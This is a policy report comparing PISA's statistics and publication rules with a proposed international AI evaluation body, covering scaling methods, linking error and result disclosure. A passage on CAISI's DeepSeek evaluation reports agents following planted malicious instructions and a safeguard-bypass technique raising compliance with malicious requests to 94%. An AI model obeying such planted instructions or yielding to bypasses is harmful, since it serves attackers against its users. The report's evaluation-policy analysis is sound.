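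The software also chooses each student's blocks of questions based on the earlier answers it can mark automatically. A strong student with hard blocks may therefore get the same percentage right as a weak student with easy ones. PISA introduced this adaptive design for reading in 2018, mathematics in 2022 and science in 2025.

### From percentages to abilities

Item response theory deals with this by using a curve that relates ability to the chance of a right answer. For questions marked simply right or wrong, PISA's current version is:

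P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a student answers the question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the student's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The last symbol, a, is the question's discrimination. The higher it is, the more the chance of success changes with a small difference in ability, according to the glossary in Waxmann's edition of Germany's PISA 2025 report. If a student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance of success is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

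Suppose a is 1 for all questions and two AI systems take different tests. The first system scores 80% on questions of difficulty −1, and the second scores 50% on questions of difficulty 1.5. Solving the formula for ability gives θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

- **First system:** −1 + ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 0.39
- **Second system:** 1.5 + ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 1.5

The system with the lower percentage has the higher ability. The formula also predicts that if the systems swapped tests, the first would score about 25% on the hard questions and the second about 92% on the easy ones.

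In this example the difficulties were known in advance. In a real assessment, statisticians have to estimate them from the same answers, which is possible because the blocks overlap. If one group takes blocks 1 and 2 and another takes blocks 2 and 3, statisticians can compare the groups on block 2 to see which is stronger. They can then tell whether block 3 is harder than block 1 or was just taken by weaker students. A computer searches for the difficulties and abilities that together make the observed answers most likely.

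The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For each subject, the OECD set the average of its member countries to 500 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 100 in the first round where that subject was the main one.

The procedure depends on a property that the manual for the statistical software Stata calls invariance. If the curve fits the data exactly, a person's estimated ability should be the same, apart from chance, whichever questions they answered. Real data never fit exactly, and most of the argument about PISA's scores is over how much the misfit matters.

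### Ten guesses per student

An hour of questions gives only a rough idea of one student's ability, so the OECD gives each student ten "plausible values" instead of a single score. It draws these at random from the range of abilities that fits the student's answers, background and results in the other subject.

To estimate a result such as a country's average, analysts calculate it once with each of the ten sets of values and report the mean. The differences between the ten results show how much uncertainty comes from the shortness of the test. If the sampling error is 2.3 points and the ten averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is √(2.3² + 1.1 × 0.6²), or 2.4 points, where the factor of 1.1 corrects for using only ten sets. Denmark's standard error in science for 2025 was 2.39.

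Plausible values also let the OECD estimate the reading ability of the 57% of students who had no reading questions. This is reasonable for national averages, because students who do well in one subject usually do well in the others. According to the OECD, the average correlation within OECD countries in 2025 was 0.87 between science and reading, and 0.80 between mathematics and reading. But any one student's values may be badly wrong. The method also needs the questionnaires, so gaps like the American one in 2025 make the plausible values less precise and leave blanks in the tables.

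A monitoring body could mostly do without plausible values, because it could give every model every question. It would need them only to describe a population too large to test in full, such as the people it compared the models with.

### Why a ten-point rise may mean nothing

The OECD compares PISA results from 2025 and 2022 using trend items, which are questions whose difficulty statisticians already know from the earlier round. About a third of the science questions in 2025 were trend items, and the reading and mathematics tests relied on them, according to Ireland's national report (Karakolidis, Duggan et al., 2026).

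The link is never perfect, since some trend items become a little easier or harder for reasons unrelated to ability. The resulting uncertainty is the linking error. It comes on top of the standard errors of the two averages being compared:

SE of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + linking error²)

Suppose a country's average scores in two rounds of an assessment have standard errors of 2.5 and 2.7 points, and the linking error is 4 points. The standard error of the change is √(6.25 + 7.29 + 16), or about 5.4 points. A change is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which here is about 11 points. Without the linking error, the threshold would be about 7 points.

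Testing more students doesn't reduce the linking error. The average of all OECD countries has a sampling error of only about 0.4 points, so nearly all the uncertainty about its trend comes from the link. With a linking error of 4, this average would have to move by about eight points for the change to be statistically significant. The linking error matters much less when comparing two countries' scores in the same round, or their changes between rounds, because it affects both countries in roughly the same way.

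A linking error of 4 points is realistic but on the high side. The OECD estimated the error between the 2012 and 2015 assessments at 3.9 points in science, 5.3 in reading and 3.5 in mathematics. Between 2018 and 2022, it was 1.6 in science, 1.5 in reading and 2.2 in mathematics.

The published results also set limits on the linking error for science between 2022 and 2025. The OECD average fell by three points, which was not statistically significant, so the linking error must have been more than about one point. Uruguay's average rose by nine points, and the OECD lists it among the countries whose scores went up. If Uruguay's standard errors were typical, that implies a linking error below about four points.

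The definition of the linking error has changed too. Until 2012, the OECD calculated it from how much the difficulty of each trend item had shifted between rounds. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points across 25 items, the linking error was 20 / √25, or 4 points. Since 2015, the OECD has recalculated the earlier round's results with the new estimates of difficulty and measured how far countries' averages move. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, conclude that the new version does not generalise the old one and reflects different kinds of uncertainty. The older figures therefore aren't strictly comparable with the recent ones. The newer method also seems less suited to estimating how different the trend would have been with other trend items.

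Readers also want to know whether a significant change is large. The OECD's rule that 20 points equal about a year of learning comes partly from countries that changed their testing dates between rounds, so students took the test after more or less schooling. But its estimates for 2015–2025 differ widely between countries. In mathematics, a year of learning equaled 29 points in Scotland and 7 in Serbia. Serbia's average fell by 23 points between 2022 and 2025, which is just over a year of learning by the general rule and more than three years by Serbia's own estimate. The OECD warns readers not to use a single number for such conversions, though its secretary-general's foreword to the same results uses one.

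### Do the rankings depend on the questions?

The best-known challenge to the scale is a 2014 paper in *Psychometrika* by Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen, statisticians at the University of Copenhagen. They reanalysed PISA's 2006 reading test, which had only 28 questions because reading was a minor subject that year. At the time, PISA used the Rasch model, a simpler curve in which every question has the same discrimination. Kreiner and Christensen found that the answers did not fit this curve and that many questions were relatively harder in some countries than in others.

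They then ranked the countries on different subsets of the questions. According to Kreiner's figures, which Tes reported in 2013, Canada could have come anywhere from 2nd to 25th out of 56 countries, the United Kingdom from 14th to 30th, and Japan from 8th to 40th.

The OECD replied that small groups of questions chosen for the purpose will always give unstable rankings, and that the full test is much more reliable. Raymond Adams of ACER, who had directed the contractors' work on PISA, argued that with so many students almost any simple model fails a strict statistical test, so what matters is how much the misfit changes the results. Adams and two colleagues had already tried a fairer version of Kreiner's exercise. Each country had rated the draft questions before the 2006 test, and when the three rescored the test using the questions each country had preferred, the rankings changed little.

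The OECD was right that subsets exaggerate the problem. If the questions' difficulty in one country departs from the international pattern by 30 points on average, the country's score is off by about 11 points on an eight-question test and about 6 on a 28-question test. But even a moderate error can change a country's rank by several places where scores are close together. In science in 2025, ten more points would have moved France, which scored 483, up seven places, and ten fewer would have moved it down eight. Singapore, at 560, would have stayed second either way. So Kreiner and Christensen gave good reasons to distrust ranks in the middle of the table, but much weaker ones to distrust the scores. The *PISA 2025 national report for England* cites their paper in its advice on comparing pupils from different countries, and separately tells readers to treat rank order with caution.

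In 2015 the OECD adopted a more flexible model. Questions can now differ in discrimination, and a question that works differently in one country can have its own difficulty there. This addresses part of the criticism, but enough questions must keep a common difficulty, because a question with its own difficulty in every country can't be used to tell which country is stronger.

In the same round, the OECD switched the test to computers and stopped marking questions wrong if students hadn't reached them by the end. It did not recalculate the earlier results. The OECD says the linking error accounts for the uncertainty these changes caused.

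PISA's new rule of ignoring unreached questions may be affecting the trend. Suppose a student has answered 20 of 30 questions, 12 of them correctly, when time starts to run out. If the student stops, PISA ignores the last ten and the result is 60%. If the student rushes through them and gets two right, the result is 14 out of 30, or 47%. The OECD reports that between 2018 and 2025 students left fewer questions unreached in the reading test and gave more answers that were fast and wrong. Some of the fall in reading scores could therefore reflect a change in how students handle the end of a test, but probably not a large part, because success rates also fell in the test's opening section of simple sentences.

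Success rates also fell fastest on tasks with long texts, so a test with more such texts would probably have shown a steeper decline. The OECD checked whether the decline was an artefact of measurement and concluded that this was unlikely. There is little doubt that performance fell, but the size of the decline depends on which trend items PISA kept.

### Three ways to put AI models on a scale

A monitoring body would face the same choices. Three existing methods use a curve like PISA's but differ in how they determine which tasks are harder.

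| Method | What makes a task hard | What the score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Other AI models do badly on it | General capability, in arbitrary units |
| METR's time horizon | Skilled people take a long time to do it | Length of task that the model completes half the time |
| Demand scales | A written guide rates it as demanding | Highest level of demand that the model can usually meet |

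**The Epoch Capabilities Index** combines the results of 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It treats each benchmark as a single long question, so the score on benchmark b of a model with capability C is about:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. Epoch AI estimates difficulties from the overlap where several models have taken the same benchmarks, as PISA does with its overlapping blocks. To fix the units, it assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

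Epoch AI's data show why such an index is necessary. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model with an index value of 142, scored 78% on mock school competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. Neither percentage is very informative alone, but the curve for each benchmark converts the score into an estimate of the same quantity. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI reported that the highest value had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year since.

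The main danger is missing results, because no model has been tested on all 41 benchmarks and developers can choose which scores to announce. If a company publishes only its model's unusually good scores, the index will be too high. In PISA, the testers decide which blocks of questions each student gets, so students can't avoid the ones they would do badly on. A monitoring body that ran all the tests itself would prevent selective reporting in the same way.

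**METR's time horizon**, which the evaluator introduced in 2025, doesn't use AI results to decide how hard a task is. Instead METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for it. The probability that a model succeeds is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, the formula gives a 16% chance of success on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 21 minutes. The time horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a task anyone could safely leave to the model.

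METR's January 2026 version used 228 tasks, mostly in software, and found that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2023. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. It called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could complete nearly all of the tasks, only 31 of which were longer than eight hours. Stronger models have come out since, and measuring their horizons will require new, longer tasks.

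**Demand scales** come from a team that includes José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), the team wrote guides for rating how much a question demands of 18 things, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or attention. Each scale starts at 0 and runs to 5 or more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the guides to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models. For each scale, they fitted a curve of this form:

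P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − d)))

d is the question's rating, k is the slope, and A is the model's ability, meaning the rating of questions it answers correctly half the time. Using all 18 ratings, the researchers correctly predicted about 88% of the time whether models such as GPT-4o would get a given question right. They also found that some benchmarks tested something other than their stated subject. For example, a set of Chinese civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge.

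This method can place a question on the scale before any model has attempted it, so questions can't leak in a field trial. That is a large practical advantage for a body that keeps writing new questions. But an AI model does the rating, and the guides reflect what people find demanding. If a kind of question is rated hard under the guides but is easy for models, the method will overestimate the models' ability.

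METR's unit is the easiest for a minister to understand, and the demand scales give the most detail. Epoch AI's index covers the most benchmarks at the lowest cost, but its unit has no meaning outside the index. A monitoring body could use all three if it kept them separate. A single figure for general capability would not show whether a model had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, for example, because strong results in mathematics could hide weak ones in hacking, or the reverse.

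### Ten test-takers who think alike

PISA requires 200 student answers to each question in a field trial. If half of them are correct, the standard error of the question's estimated difficulty is about 0.14 units, assuming its discrimination parameter, a, is 1. With ten frontier models instead of 200 students, the standard error is about 0.63. An error of that size can make a model with a 50% chance of answering the question correctly appear to have a 35% or 65% chance.

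Ten models also provide less information than ten unrelated students, because developers train them on much the same text and sometimes on one another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of results, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the correlation between models' results on a question is 0.5, ten models provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about two, independent models. A hundred models would also provide only about as much as two.

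Running each model many times doesn't solve this, since repeated attempts by one model are not new test-takers. But repeating a question does let a tester observe a model's probability of success directly, whereas statisticians can only infer a student's from other people's answers. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that this makes some basic assumptions of the Rasch model testable for AI. An evaluator could check, for instance, whether a model that is more likely than another to solve an easy question is also more likely to solve a hard one. If it isn't, the two models don't belong on a single scale.

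A single scale often fails for AI models because they are unevenly capable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of Epoch AI's index posted on the forum LessWrong, uses four scales instead: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to act as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. It also includes groups of people. By summer 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though according to the post this may show broad recall more than the ability to do science. The best models were about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

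Four scales fit the data better than one, but they are harder to estimate from so few models. Four of the ten runs of the calculation settled on a second solution, which placed the human groups slightly differently and shifted the dates at which AI would overtake them by a few months to years. PISA has a similar problem in principle, but its hundreds of thousands of students make alternative solutions much less likely. A monitoring body should repeat its calculations from different starting points, as this project did, and publish any disagreement between the results along with the estimate.

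People could also supply some of the independent test-takers that AI lacks. The budget sketched earlier covers 1,000 people taking the same tests, and their answers would show quite precisely how difficult ordinary questions are for humans. But strong models fail some visual puzzles that children solve at a glance, and they answer obscure factual questions that almost no one can. Statisticians would treat this as differential item functioning between people and machines, and it would affect far more questions than it does between Swedish and English students. The human results would therefore be best for giving the scale meaning, and the models' own results could be used to check which questions work differently for AI.

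### Questions that become too easy

A question measures ability most precisely when the test-taker has an even chance of solving it. For N questions of the same difficulty, with a equal to 1, the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 / √(N × P × (1 − P)). The table applies this formula to a test of 100 questions.

| Right answers | Ability above the questions' difficulty | Margin of error |
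| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.0 | ±0.4 |
| 80 | 1.4 | ±0.5 |
| 95 | 2.9 | ±0.9 |
| 98 | 3.9 | ±1.4 |
| 99 | 4.6 | ±2.0 |

Going from 98 to 99 right answers out of 100 implies as much progress as going from 50 to 67, but one lucky answer could produce it. Near the top, results also depend on faults in the test. If two of the 100 questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98. Benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot on benchmarks with the steepest curves, so these saturate first.

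PISA largely avoids saturation because it gives strong students harder blocks of questions and because 15-year-olds in 2025 were no more able than those in 2015. But an AI benchmark has to work for models that don't exist yet. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another post on LessWrong, describes the choice facing someone building a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty measure models near that level very precisely and all others poorly, while questions of widely varying difficulty work for many models but measure each one less precisely.

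With 1,000 questions at one level, the formula gives a standard error of 0.06 for a model at that level and 0.39 for one that is five units better. If the questions are spread evenly from five units below that level to five above, the standard errors are about 0.10 in the middle and 0.14 at the top. Spreading the questions reduces precision only a little and keeps the test useful for much longer, so a monitoring body should include many questions that no current model can solve. Models will score zero on these questions at first, which may make them hard to justify to the governments paying for them.

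Linking is the harder problem, because AI models change much faster than students. A model might get half the questions in a set right one year, and its successor, four units more able, might get 98% right the next. With 30 such questions as the only link, the standard error of the estimated progress is about 1.4 units, a third of the progress itself. If the 30 questions were two units harder, the older model would solve 12% of them and the newer one 88%, and the standard error would fall to 0.8. The best link questions are therefore ones that were too hard for last year's models, but a tester who looked only at what worked well last time would choose easier ones.

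A body that tested models every quarter would have to link its scale four times a year, while PISA does so only once every three or four years. If each link adds an independent error of 0.2 units, the total error after three years, or 12 links, is 0.2 × √12, or about 0.7 units. Testing the same older, downloadable models every quarter would keep these errors from accumulating, because each new set of questions would link back to the same group of models. After a year or two, though, the new questions will be so hard that the old models solve almost none of them. The body will then have to test newer reference models alongside the old ones on the same questions, and add the uncertainty of that step to every long-term comparison it publishes.

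## How results are published, and how governments and companies push back

Published results will embarrass some of the people who helped produce them, so PISA relies on rules that governments accepted before they knew their scores, including a common release date and a limit on withdrawals. These rules protect the scores but do little to control what politicians claim the scores prove. AI developers could interfere more than education ministries can, because they hold much of the evidence and use good scores to sell their products.

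### From database to headline

Under the OECD's technical standards, each country first receives a database of its own students' and principals' answers. The OECD can't share these data with other participants until the country has had a chance to comment and its national authorities have approved the release. A country may withdraw its data only before it gains access to anyone else's, so its government can't wait to see whether other countries did better before deciding.

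A government can still guess from its own students' answers that its score has fallen, and withdraw for that reason. The rule does not require the OECD to announce the withdrawal.

Everyone who sees the combined database early signs a confidentiality agreement. The contractors have no right to publish anything, and no country may publish its own results before the common date. The OECD's *Quality Standards for PISA* also gives experts from every country several chances to comment on the draft report. OECD staff must give a reason when they can't act on a comment, so governments can object to the text but can't veto it.

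| Date | Step in PISA 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | English pupils sit the test |
| February 2026 | Technical advisers judge the quality of each country's data |
| 7 July 2026 | Date of the database behind England's national report |
| 7 September 2026 | Journalists receive briefings and copies under embargo |
| 8 September 2026, 9:30 CEST | The OECD publishes the main results |
| April and May 2027 | Results follow for English and for digital learning |

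The OECD (2026) scheduled embargoed briefings for journalists in Australia, New Zealand, Korea, Japan, France and Spain, and offered copies of the report 24 hours before the launch. An embargo gives reporters time to read, but it also means they all publish at once. Schools Week published an article nine minutes after the launch, with a headline about a "rise across board" for England.

Eighteen months from test to report is within the OECD's target of two years, but it would be far too slow for AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR estimated in January 2026, 18 months is 4.5 doublings, so by publication the newest models could complete tasks about 23 times as long as the tested models could. With a six-week delay, the factor would be about 1.3.

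Publishing results in six weeks is realistic. CAISI, the American institute, published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 about six weeks after the model's release in August 2025. METR published its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, but even then Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, four days later.

### What people claimed about England

*Highs in the East, Lows in the West, and Concerns All Around* (Hatch and Banerjee, 2026) reports that England rose into the top ten in all three subjects. But its mathematics score had not changed since 2022 and was lower than in 2006, 2009, 2012 and 2015. Its reading score rose by one point, and its science score improved a lot, but only to where it had been between 2006 and 2012. England climbed because so many other countries did worse, according to *A flawed Pis-a evidence* (Severs, 2026) in the education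 magazine Tes.

The results mattered politically because the government was preparing to change a school system that two Conservative ministers, Michael Gove and Nick Gibb, had reshaped after 2010. Supporters of their reforms, which favoured traditional teaching, treated the results as proof of success. Opponents emphasised the caveats about the scores, then used pupils' questionnaire answers to blame the reforms for a crisis of belonging in schools. The government argued that high rankings should not mask a decade without progress, according to Tes' *DfE hails 'strong' Pisa results, but makes case for change* (2026).

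The best argument for England's reforms is that its reading and mathematics scores held while those of Scotland and Wales, which adopted more progressive reforms, kept falling. Ashman (2026), in *A first look at PISA 2025*, calls this comparison "the United Kingdom experiment". Severs objects that England had the same scores before the reforms, but holding steady while similar countries decline could be an achievement. Still, nobody assigned the reforms at random, and few English schools follow the Gove and Gibb model in full, so PISA can't show whether the reforms made the difference. Bokhove (2026), in *Are England's Pisa 2025 results really worth celebrating?*, complains of claims that "stretch what the data tells us".

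The OECD's quality standards forbid causal claims that don't rest on experiments or comparable methods, including in launch material. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann (2026), mostly followed this rule in *International launch of PISA 2025*. He said that more screen time and less reading for pleasure had "gone hand in hand" with weaker results. But he also listed six policy priorities and concluded that PISA 2025 "points to a clear way forward", a much stronger claim than a correlation can support.

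Other countries' results show why caution is needed. Hatch and Banerjee note that Iceland had the largest ten-year fall in reading and science, yet its students mostly reported less digital distraction than average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, the education researcher María del Mar Sánchez Vera points out that PISA asks students how many hours they spend learning with devices. So an hour with a digital textbook counts the same as an hour programming a robot.

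Readers would similarly draw too much from an AI monitoring body's results. They would quickly treat a high score on software tasks as a forecast about programmers' jobs. The body could state beside each scale which conclusions the score doesn't support, and leave policy advice to others.

### Governments that acted and governments that left

Germany's reaction to its first PISA results is the standard example of a ranking that changed policy. The results, published in December 2001, gave German students an average reading score of 484, against an OECD average of 500. The press called it the "PISA shock". That month the education ministers of the German states agreed on seven areas for action. They adopted common national standards in 2003 and 2004 and set up an institute to test students against them. The federal government put €4 billion into all-day schools.

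Germany's reading score rose to 508 by 2012, then fell to 480 in 2022, below where it had started. The ranking clearly helped bring about the reforms, but it is much harder to say whether the reforms caused the rise.

Other governments reacted by leaving:

- **India:** Two states, Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh, took the 2009 test in a late extension, and the results in December 2011 put them near the bottom of 74 participants. Officials objected that the questions didn't suit Indian students' backgrounds, and India stayed out of the next rounds. In 2019 it agreed to return for the round that the pandemic later moved to 2022, but it didn't take part.
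- **Mexico:** Its students took the TIMSS test in 1995, but the government withdrew the results before publication. Mexicans saw them only years later, after a change of government.

In December 2016 the OECD itself left Argentina out of its PISA 2015 comparisons, because the list of schools used to draw the sample was incomplete. Only the city of Buenos Aires, which had a valid sample of its own, got a comparable score. The new government of Mauricio Macri blamed its predecessor, which had been in office during the test.

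Mexico's withdrawal worked because nobody had to report it. A monitoring body should name every developer that agreed to a test and then withdrew, and give the date it withdrew.

### The case for rankings and the end of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index offers better evidence than PISA on whether rankings make governments act. The index began in 2003 by scoring countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank later added rankings, which eventually covered 190 economies. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2019 that governments responded to the public rankings and chose reforms with them in mind. After Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the ranking a goal, India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. But India's score was based only on Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities did the most to raise its rank.

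Rankings also create a reason to tamper with data. In 2020 the Bank suspended the index after finding irregularities. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired, reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. China ranked 78th, the same as the year before, but would have dropped to 85th without the changes. At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital and wanted China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's former chief executive, denied wrongdoing and kept her job as head of the International Monetary Fund. The Bank ended the index and replaced it with Business Ready, which has no overall ranking.

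Tampering with PISA would be harder to hide, because the OECD releases the students' answers for free with the first report and outsiders can recalculate the scores, whereas the Bank kept the individual expert replies behind its scores confidential. An AI body could publish its marking records with each result and log every change to the data with the name of the person who made it.

The 2014 open letter to the OECD objected to the effects of PISA rankings on schools. For AI, the bigger objection is that capability rankings reward the wrong thing. A country that rises in PISA's rankings may have better-educated teenagers, but a developer that rises in a ranking of hacking ability has built a more dangerous product and given its rivals a reason to catch up. Rankings make more sense for safeguards, because competition would push developers to improve them.

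The body could report the level each model has reached instead of ranking the models. Journalists could still sort the scores themselves, so the body should also show which differences are too small to mean anything. If two models get 83 and 87 out of 100 questions right, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about ten points.

### Scores as advertising

Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish when they announce new models. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd.

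Later that month, a paper called *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the best of many scores tends to inflate the result, whatever the developer intends. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would, on average, be about 20 points above the variants' true level by chance alone.

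PISA's withdrawal rule limits selective publication by countries, since each gets one attempt per round and must decide whether to withdraw before it can compare its results with others'. An AI body could prevent companies from publishing only their best results by publishing the result of every version it tests. It could also let companies use its name in advertisements only if they quote the score with its margin of error.

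### What Anthropic redacted

Companies can also shape results by controlling the evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access so that the evaluator could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

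The access still exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

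According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range was too wide for anyone to know that the figure was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

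In May, METR (2026) had also published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR access again that autumn despite this public criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company's August report with a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. If only companies that volunteer face this kind of review, those that disclose the least will look best.

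PISA allows redaction on much narrower grounds. A country may remove variables from the public data when they would significantly raise the risk of someone identifying a student, school or teacher. Researchers can apply to see, under a confidentiality agreement, data that the OECD has left out of the public files.

A monitoring body could likewise draw up a short list of acceptable reasons for redaction and have a referee, rather than the company, apply it. The risk of helping competitors is a difficult reason to judge. Publishing a technique that makes research faster could speed up the race that worries evaluators, so a company should be able to protect its methods. But nearly any evidence about a company's pace could help a competitor. The referee could let a company redact how it achieved a speed-up, but not how large the speed-up was.

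### Governments that test their rivals' models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran most of the tests on its own servers, using model weights that DeepSeek had published. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

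Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said CAISI's findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Some developers of open models replied that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security scandal. They argued that it had found no spyware in the weights, and that anyone could run the models on a private machine.

CAISI's security findings are easier to trust than its choice of what to test, which was more political. Anyone can download the same weights and try the same attacks, so readers don't have to rely on CAISI's reputation. CAISI also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and it ran no matching test for official American narratives. DeepSeek's models may well repeat more propaganda than American models, but the evaluation could not have shown it if American models repeated more.

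In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own scores suggested. Private test questions may explain some of the difference, but outsiders can't check them.

Chinese researchers also test American models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory included several in a risk analysis in July 2025. But the leading American companies publish few weights and bar customers in China, so American evaluators can examine Chinese models far more closely than Chinese evaluators can examine American ones.

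Countries in PISA test their own students under rules set by others, whereas national institutes now test a rival country's products under rules they set themselves. A monitoring body could accept these results if an institute from a third country repeated a sample of the tests and both institutes used questions from the common pool. Singapore or Canada could do this for Chinese models without anyone's permission, but for American models their institutes would need at least an ordinary customer account.

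### Who would host the body

The rivalry between the US and China extends to international AI institutions. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The same week, the White House published a plan that included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. A year later, a background paper for an international dialogue on AI was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026).

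A host government can delay visas or pressure staff before the release of embarrassing results. A body based in Shanghai would struggle to convince the US government that a Chinese model's good score was honest, and a body based in Washington would have the same problem convincing the Chinese government about American models. The IEA already divides its work among three cities. A monitoring body could go further and give sealed copies of each report to institutes in several countries to publish at the same time, so that no single government could stop publication.

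### What to publish, and when

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and trusted evaluators can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who must withhold a set of questions should still explain how they wrote and validated it, and perhaps give invented examples.

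This works well for questions and methods of attack. It is harder to decide whether to publish the finding itself. Announcing that a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon tells criminals which model to steal or trick. Keeping quiet leaves other governments unaware of a danger that may reach them too, and lets a company go on selling the model as safe. On balance, the body should publish the fact that a model has crossed a threshold, because this gives an attacker little practical help, but withhold the tasks and transcripts that would help an attacker.

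Developers need time to fix a weakness before the public hears about it, but an open-ended delay would let them bury it. Security researchers usually set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for instance, gives software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. A monitoring body could use the same limit for attack methods and a much shorter one for scores:

| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
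| 0 | Testing begins, after each developer has agreed in writing to publication |
| 21 | Each developer receives its own results and nobody else's |
| 28 | Deadline for corrections and requests to redact |
| 35 | The referee rules on redactions |
| 42 | The body publishes all results together, with the developers' comments |

The developers would know their own scores three weeks before the public. Several of the largest are listed on stock exchanges or belong to companies that are, so an early score could be inside information. The agreement should forbid trading on it, and the body should publish scores when the main markets are closed.

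If the body finds an immediate danger, it should tell all member governments at once instead of waiting until day 42. This includes governments whose companies compete with the developer. If the body told only the developer's own government, that government could decide whether the others found out.
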